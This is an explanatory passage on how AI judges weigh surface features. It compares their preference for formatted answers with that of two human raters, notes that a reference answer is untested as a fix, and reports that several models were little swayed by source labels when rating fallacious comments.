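As with human evaluators, a correct reference answer might help an AI judge more than an instruction to ignore the prose. Soumik included a reference answer among the nine strategies but left it out of the main results. No known study has measured whether a reference reduces an AI judge's reliance on style. It could also introduce a new bias if the judge favoured answers written in the reference's style.

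### People and AI judges on the same material

People and AI judges can differ in how much a surface feature affects them. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs in which only the formatting differed. The two people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but the comparison suggests that most of these judges favored formatting more than a human reader would.

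The pattern was reversed for source labels. Nahar and colleagues found that human participants were less critical of fallacies they attributed to people. The researchers also gave the comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made little difference to the models' ratings of logic, so there was almost no bias for prompting to reduce. The labels still had little effect when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

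Being less affected by labels did not make the models better at recognising bad arguments. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones on the five-point scale, close to the difference of about 1.3 points among people who were not told that a human was the main author. Claude gave the lowest ratings of the three models to both fallacious and sound comments, and its ratings of the two differed by only 0.66 points.
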